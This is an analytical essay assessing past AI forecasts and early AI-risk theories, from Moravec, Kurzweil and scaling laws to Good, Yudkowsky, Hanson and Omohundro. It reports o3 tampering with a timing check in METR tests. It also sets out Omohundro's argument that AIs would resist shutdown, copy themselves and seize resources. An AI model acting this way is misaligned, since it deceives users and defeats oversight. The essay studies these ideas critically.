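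More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes Charles Platt's similar observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that this distance is convenient because it falls within the listeners' lifetimes but probably after the forecaster's career ends.

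Experts tend to judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, because the proof may need an idea nobody has had. Human-level AI may need such an idea too.

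### What researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander compared the median answers with events and found them too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only miss outside the researchers' 90 per cent range was for Angry Birds, a video game at which AI had still not beaten the best human players.

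Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By the time Alexander wrote, machines had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the new median forecasts and some before the survey itself. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey ended, and the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

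Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. Alexander infers that many respondents were partly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, which was about right in 2016 and much too long in 2022. The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation.

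### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an unusually large number of checkable predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, and Armstrong and colleagues divided that description into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed the statements in random order, for a total of 531 assessments, about three per statement. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

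| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

The volunteers judged 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108, and later 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues still consider 42 per cent impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to judge the same statements, so there is no good standard of comparison. In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar assessment of the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged only about a quarter true or weakly true.

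Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns was supposed to explain the speed of both biological evolution and technological progress. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A large meteorite could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, so a law that fixes the pace of evolution conflicts with ordinary biology and geology. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it. The part of the law about computers holds up much better under this test, because computing kept improving through several changes of technology. Kurzweil's successful forecasts came mainly from extending that trend and do little to support the general theory.

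### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec's forecast also started from computing power, but it included an argument about how much a brain needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions a second.
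3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

He then extended the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his expectations had changed considerably over the years.

| Date of estimate | Operations a second | Expected machine |
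|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, which shows how sensitive the estimate was to the choice of scaling method. The date hardly changed because the price of computing had meanwhile fallen faster than he expected.

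The hardware forecast has done well. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about $3 for a billion operations a second, while Moravec's trend implied about $1. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do nearly 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not exactly the instructions Moravec counted.

Moravec's argument about intelligence assumed that all brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that researchers would find suitable programs soon after getting the hardware. He supported it by noting that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain when it beat Kasparov, and that Kasparov could plausibly use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison is weak evidence.

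Moravec had better evidence that lack of hardware had held AI back. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, because the field spread its money over more and cheaper machines. Once this figure began to rise, programs got better at reading text and recognising speech. On this question Moravec was much closer to the truth than his adviser, John McCarthy, who had argued that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

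But a $1,600 graphics card can't run the best AI systems of 2026, and training them on one would take far too long. By an outside estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A machine that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 6,000 years. Moravec foresaw that companies would train a system once on a large computer and then copy the result. He suggested a factory computer with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the one in each robot. That computer would still have needed about six years to train GPT-4.

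He also compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This order was only partly right. Robots still struggle with housework, as it implies, but language models could hold a fluent conversation before they could solve the hardest school competition problems in mathematics.

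### Legg's forecast for 2025

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, considered 2025 the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. He put the average at 2028 and gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years.

Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and one reached that speed on the standard test in 2022. He also expected 10²⁰ before 2030, but the fastest machine on that test in late 2024 was still below 2 × 10¹⁸. Large clusters of AI chips can reach 10²⁰, but only with less precise arithmetic.

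Legg concluded that hardware was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He relied on neuroscience to answer it. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, and specialists told him they already understood this part fairly well. They understood much less about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to take over its role. He named several promising methods.

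Developers mostly moved on from the methods Legg listed. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, was not among them, although it arguably fits his general description of a powerful model that learns patterns over time. Reinforcement learning did become an important part of training. Legg was therefore roughly right about the main components, though he did not know how one of them would be built.

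Commenting on the post, Carl Shulman objected that to be 90 per cent confident in such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI and those he had asked gave similar estimates, but he admitted that his sample was probably biased. In 2011 he gave a much more cautious forecast, with 2050 as the year by which he was 90 per cent confident.

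Legg's most likely year has passed, and people disagree about whether current systems are close enough to count. He had predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did, which is plausible but makes the forecast harder to refute. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now gives even odds that an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do will exist by 2028. He expects AI with the full range of human abilities, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Either milestone could still fall within his 2009 range.

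### Scaling laws

The most precise successful forecasts in AI concern loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to model size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

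In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In each case the error fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. Earlier theoretical work suggested that β should be 0.5 or 1, but the team measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. Quadrupling the data halves the error if β is 0.5, but reduces it by only 9 per cent if β is 0.07. The regularity was useful for forecasting even though the available theory had given the wrong values for β.

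Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published similar laws for language models in 2020. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss followed approximately

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. With ten times as much computation, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by about 11 per cent. A loss of 3.0 would become about 2.67. The model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among, would fall from about 20 to between 14 and 15. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

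Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. They attributed it partly to a training setting, the schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments to the parameters, which the earlier experiments had not matched to the length of each run. Their formula was

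L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and nearly five times as much data. The formula gives 1.94 for Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

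The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. Kaplan's formula has no such constant, so its predicted loss approaches zero as the model and training set grow. Both formulas fit the existing measurements, but their predictions diverge at much larger scales.

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss before training finished. The prediction was accurate, although it was based on models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Marcus had objected that scaling laws were only observations and might not last. He was right that an observed pattern need not continue, but this one held up to GPT-4's scale.

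Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises much more, from about 11 to 35 per cent. To predict an ability from a scaling law, a forecaster has to know how the ability depends on loss, and Kaplan's formula does not describe that relationship for arithmetic, chess or honesty. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on one set of programming problems, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

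### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first but later held them back, and the breakthrough came from large-scale search or learning. He expected the pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

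Sutton generalizes mainly from past cases, and his conclusion fits the history of Cyc and hand-written grammars well. It was also a better guide to the following years than most of the theories in earlier sections. But he chose the examples after knowing how they turned out, and they are less clear-cut than his essay suggests. Deep Blue depended on enormous search, but its developers also tuned it with the help of grandmasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that people had designed the structure of the successful image-recognition networks specifically for images and had labelled their training data.

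Researchers also cannot tell from the lesson which method will succeed next. The General Problem Solver used search, so someone applying the lesson in 1960 could have recommended running it on bigger computers. Sutton himself does not consider large language models a clear example of the lesson. In a 2025 interview he argued that they depend heavily on text from people, and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them. Others cite his essay to support scaling language models.

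### Forecasters who expected too little

People without a strong theory of intelligence have often made large errors too. When MATH, a collection of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions, was released in 2021, the best model solved about 7 per cent of them. Its creators observed that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms.

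Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, then organised a contest in which superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, estimated future scores. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecast was lower than theirs. The actual score was 50 per cent. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the superforecasters expected 57 per cent and the actual score was 68 per cent.

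The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with further training on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common of its many answers to each problem. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* was partly right that larger models alone would not be enough. But the new methods were simple and arrived within 18 months, so the slow earlier trend was a poor guide to how soon scores would rise.

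In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level by solving five of the six problems. The institute reviewed the tournament that year and found that, on four AI benchmarks including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened. The specialists had done better, but their average was still low at 24.6 per cent.

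Participants also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. An outside estimate put the cost of training Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, at about $190 million.

Some errors went the other way. Prieto (2023) studied 69 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so an overall average would have hidden both. About 70 per cent of the forecasts were better than treating every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely, which is a low standard.

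Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Some of the starting scores rose soon after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced o3.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
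| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters already followed AI closely, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from.

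### What the better forecasts had in common

The more accurate forecasts usually concerned something people had already measured several times, such as the price of computing or the loss of a language model. They often looked only a short way ahead, and forecasters could learn from their errors. After his poor forecast in 2021, Steinhardt predicted the next year's MATH and MMLU scores much more accurately. Forecasters in the 2021 MATH contest were also predicting a measured score only a year ahead, but the test was new and they had no feedback yet.

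The evidence that short-range forecasts are more accurate is mixed. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate than his predictions for 2019, but Prieto found that forecasts were no less accurate on questions that closed about two years ahead than on those that closed less than a year ahead. The gap between those two time ranges may be too small to matter.

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who in 2015 criticised the attention paid to AI risk, gives more credit to theory. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says that the case for taking AI seriously had to rely on a priori reasoning and extrapolation at the time, and that this "turned out to work shockingly well". One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that AI investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, spending was heading for $650 billion to $700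 billion. But this forecast mainly extended a trend. Matthews also chose a group he already knew had been right about AI's importance, and he concedes that similar speculation by the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, went badly wrong. The risk theorists he praises made more specific claims, which need separate assessment.

This record does not justify ranking trend extrapolation above theory in general. Trend forecasters often choose questions for which good data exist, while people turn to theory for questions that no data can yet answer. Those questions are harder, so comparing the two success rates is unfair. Trend forecasts are also narrower. Moravec could predict the price of a computer from a graph, but he needed a theory of the brain to predict what that computer could do.

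A fair test would ask people with different theories to forecast the same outcomes for the same dates. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed came close, because its participants disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

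## How have early theories of AI risk fared?

Many of the people who first warned that advanced AI could be dangerous based their warnings on a theory of how intelligence works. Most of their predicted dates were wrong, and several misjudged how people would build capable machines. Some of their claims about how such machines would behave look stronger in 2026 than when they made them. Their central claim, that people would lose control of a machine far more capable than themselves, remains untested because nobody has built such a machine.

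### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

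Muehlhauser collected Good's forecasts, which moved later as the years passed.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 13 to 30 years, if anyone built one within a century |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before the end of the century |
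| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

Good based the 1978 date on an argument about evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much more expensive version would match a baby, and a slightly more expensive one would match a baby Newton. People could then educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. The argument assumes that engineers will find each step about as hard as evolution did. This assumption fits Moravec's paradox, but developers built language models without first matching a lizard's ability to get around.

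All of Good's dates have passed, and the forecasts failed by his own definition. He was more accurate about what the machine would be like. In the 1965 paper, he expected it to need a very large artificial neural network and to be good with language, a bold guess when most researchers preferred symbolic methods.

Good forecast an intelligence explosion if an ultraintelligent machine were built, and none has been. The forecast also depends on the auxiliary assumption that machines get better at design faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose each machine works 10 per cent faster at design than the one before, but the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work to find. Each generation then takes about 9 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. If the next improvement takes only 5 per cent more work, each generation takes about 5 per cent less time and progress speeds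 up. Which case is closer to the truth does not follow from Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

### Yudkowsky's first deadlines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did more than almost anyone else to develop the modern argument that AI could destroy humanity. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) describes the forecasts behind this plan.

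In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. A superhuman AI was supposed to arrive first and prevent this. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the same statement, he called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding.

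The institute planned to write the program itself. It designed a programming language, Flare, that it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought that a very small team of brilliant people with a deep enough theory of the mind might succeed. Both forecasts failed, and Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the institute's designs from those years. The theory was wrong as well as the date, because the plan assumed that a few people who understood how a mind is organised could write one by hand.

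By the time he debated the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had given up these deadlines and said that nobody knew in which decade AI would arrive. But he still expected researchers to understand intelligence before they built it. In blog posts from 2007 and 2008, he criticised those who hoped that intelligence would emerge from a large neural network even though they could not explain how. He argued that having units that resemble brain cells was no more reason to expect a network to think than gluing feathers to a machine was reason to expect it to fly.

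Developers have since built very capable systems in roughly the way Yudkowsky distrusted, and he has acknowledged that deep learning advanced sooner and further than he had argued. However, he never called this route impossible. He warned in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that growing computing power would make it easier to build AI without a deep understanding of cognition, but would not make the AI any safer. The first part of that warning has come true. The second is harder to judge, since developers have also used computing power to train models to behave well.

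### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's exchange with Hanson took place mainly in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the original blog posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local leap in ability. Yudkowsky described a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement" that finds some deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Within weeks or even hours, the AI would be far more capable than anything else in the world.

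According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI progress to look more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, and each invention would make others possible, as the steam engine made the railway possible. He thought an economy with intelligent machines would grow very quickly by present standards, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, so that no single AI could leave everyone else behind.

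*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* scores the side predictions on which strong evidence has since appeared. It judges each one by whether later events would have surprised Yudkowsky's readers or Hanson's readers more. The table draws on that review and takes account of the objections to it.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
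| Which will come first, AI software or a working computer copy of a human brain? | AI software | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky was right |
| Can developers easily apply an improvement in one AI system to others? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson was right |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Disputed |
| Does advanced AI need enormous computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson was right about AI so far |
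| Will one AI suddenly leave the rest of the world behind? | Probably | Probably not | Untested |

Yudkowsky made a good objection to Cyc. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. In Cyc, "tiger" might become "G0427", and someone reading the database would notice that most of its apparent knowledge had come from their own understanding of the words. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

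On sharing, Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each saw an apple and formed their own concepts of it, they would in effect think in different languages, even if they had the same design. In 2008 every research group used a different design, so it was reasonable to doubt that one group's improvement would help another. Most groups now use transformers, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Developers can also combine some trained networks by averaging their parameters. But commenters on the review pointed out that this usually works only for networks that began as copies of the same one, and that companies still train most new models largely from scratch. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had won this point.

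Yudkowsky's clearest miss concerned computing power. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The next year AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, did this by running on graphics chips, which let its designers train a much larger network than before in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold.

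Yudkowsky's estimate could still be true, because it concerned the best possible program rather than the ones people have written. One commenter also argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. But someone who used Yudkowsky's estimate to plan for the 2010s would have expected clever ideas to matter much more than large computers, and would have been badly wrong.

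Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting a sudden leap from a small project. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and the known principles of the brain did not look very complicated. A fairly small change in brain design seemed to separate people from chimpanzees, and natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepts that the genome's size may show that about 10 million lines of code would be enough to train a model with a person's abilities. But he points out that a short program can still need an enormous amount of computation to run.

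An exchange about economic growth shows how large a leap these reasons were meant to support. Hanson asked about output rising by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this was too fast, except perhaps at the very end. He suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, then a rise by a factor of 10² to 10⁶ before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thinks that even a much smaller jump would need far stronger evidence than Yudkowsky offered. The leading systems of 2026 come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computers, so the basement scenario now seems very unlikely. Whether the leap would happen is still an open question, because nobody has yet observed what follows when an AI becomes better than people at AI research.

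The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but that a different weighting could put him about level with Yudkowsky or well ahead. Some readers disagree. One commenter thinks Hanson's theory implied that deep learning could not work, because he expected intelligence to need many separately engineered skills. Another thought most of Yudkowsky's arguments could be repaired but could not see how to defend Hanson's. Careful readers still disagree about who was right on events that have already happened, which suggests that some of the original forecasts were too vague to score.

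### Garfinkel's critique

By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate out of respect for him. He argued that they should give it no more weight than the estimate of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. He took AI risk seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in per cent. (Misaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what people want.)

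Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's bold claims that had failed or that Garfinkel considered overconfident. Besides the forecasts about nanotechnology, early AI and AI built in a basement, the list included Yudkowsky's confidence in the case for AI risk itself. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had important gaps, since many assumed that AI's abilities would leap very quickly, an assumption later writers found less convincing.

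Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record. After the discussion, he conceded that he should have explained how he had found the examples and that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

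Some commenters objected to using such old material, since Yudkowsky had publicly disowned what he wrote in those years and almost anyone could be embarrassed by opinions from their youth. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast was not a passing opinion, because Yudkowsky had helped found an organisation and devoted years of work to it. The forecast also closely resembled his later one about AI, since in both cases he expected a new technology to kill everyone soon.

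Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with no obvious errors have mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general picture a lot of weight, because the hard part is working out which ideas deserve attention. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued that people should also judge thinkers by the visible quality of their reasoning. In his view, the power of general intelligence and the many known weaknesses of human thinking were already enough to make a sudden leap very likely.

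Other participants explained why the exact probability matters. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent engineered pandemics can save humanity in only one possible future in 10,000. If the figure is 50 per cent, such work loses at most half its value. Someone choosing between the two problems therefore needs to know how large the AI risk is, not just that it is worth taking seriously.

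Garfinkel chose his examples because they were errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often Yudkowsky was wrong. But they are enough to refute the claim that his record is exceptionally good. Ngo's point also has some merit, because in 2008 few people thought AI would matter this much this soon, and both Yudkowsky and Hanson took it seriously.

### Understanding values and caring about them

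In a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes by making whatever outcome the user describes happen. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, throwing her out. They could add that she must survive, but the device might then leave her badly injured. Yudkowsky concluded that no short list of conditions covers everything people care about.

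Many readers took such stories to mean that it would be extremely hard to describe human values to a machine. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that part of this problem had turned out to be much easier than MIRI's researchers expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 could judge descriptions of everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, though nobody had needed to write out a list of human values for it. It would not count the explosion as a rescue. Barnett said explicitly that he was not claiming MIRI had predicted that AI would never understand people.

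Yudkowsky and others replied that the problem had always been to get the right values into a machine's goals. Getting them into its knowledge was easier, they said, because any sufficiently intelligent system would learn what people want as it learned about the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI with the goal of making people happy that puts electrodes in their brains. The AI may well understand that its programmers meant something else, he wrote, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Bensinger had made the same distinction in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

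These texts show that the best-known risk theorists did not generally predict that AI would fail to understand human values, though other passages are less clear. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considered an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling people and later fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, which suggests that it learned the wrong concept. Barnett's claim was also narrower than many of the replies to it. It concerned how hard it would be to get a usable description of human values at all, and he has a good case on that point.

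Yudkowsky's side also argues that a description can work well in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome it rates highest. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a million. Someone who asks it about 20 plans will probably never notice, but a machine that examines a billion plans will encounter about a thousand mistakes, and the highest-rated plan may well be one of them.

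Small-scale evidence from 2025 supports the distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it said no in all ten trials. So o3 could recognise the user's intention and still act against it. This doesn't show that getting a model to care is harder in general than getting it to know, because developers have trained models to follow most people's intentions most of the time. The claim that getting models to care will become much harder as they grow more capable is still disputed.

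### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, a claim now known as instrumental convergence. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to resist being turned off because it couldn't play afterward, to acquire more computers because they could improve its play, and to protect its goal because it would play less chess if someone changed it. Omohundro wrote that without special precautions such a robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

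Armstrong and colleagues examined this argument in 2014 and split it into two claims. They considered the weak claim, that AI systems *could* develop these drives, nearly certain. The chess robot gets better at reaching its goal at each step, so nothing in its programming would prevent the change. They found that the strong claim, that AI systems *very likely would* develop the drives, needs several more assumptions.

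Armstrong and colleagues first considered people as a possible counterexample to Omohundro's strong claim about AI drives. People are intelligent, but many turn down powerful careers or do little to improve their own reasoning. Defending the claim requires assuming either that intelligent machines will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that such people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was plausible but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

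Another assumption concerns a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It implies that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the average value of some numerical score, called a utility function. An agent that violates the conditions can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap they prefer. If they start with juice, they will pay to swap it for coffee, then tea, then juice again, ending up with the same drink and three pence less.

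Omohundro inferred that an AI would want to turn itself into a consistent maximiser of utility. Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons why it might not:

- The full calculation is far too expensive for any real machine, so an AI could get only part of the benefit.
- People are inconsistent, but they rarely lose money this way again and again. An AI that loses only small amounts has little reason to change.
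- An agent that maximises one score will sacrifice anything the score leaves out. An AI that does not fully understand its own values might consider the change too dangerous.
- A group of agents might agree not to become strict maximisers for the sake of getting along.

They added that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. Calling an AI a maximiser therefore doesn't help predict what it will do unless we also know something about the function. Omohundro's conclusions apply best to an AI that has a simple goal and will give up everything else for it. Armstrong and colleagues considered this a fairly reasonable assumption in 2014, when most of the goals people imagined for AI were simple. It is a less natural description of a language model trained on the writing of millions of people and then on human ratings.

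Armstrong and colleagues still found the theory useful. They compared it to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified buyers and sellers but help economists think about real ones. Designers could start from Omohundro's model and explain how their own system would differ from it. Armstrong and colleagues also noticed that critics kept proposing easy ways to avoid the danger, and that each proposal had a flaw. They treated this as weak evidence for Omohundro's theory, since it suggests that any simple new objection will probably fail too.

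### The evidence on drives from 2025 and 2026

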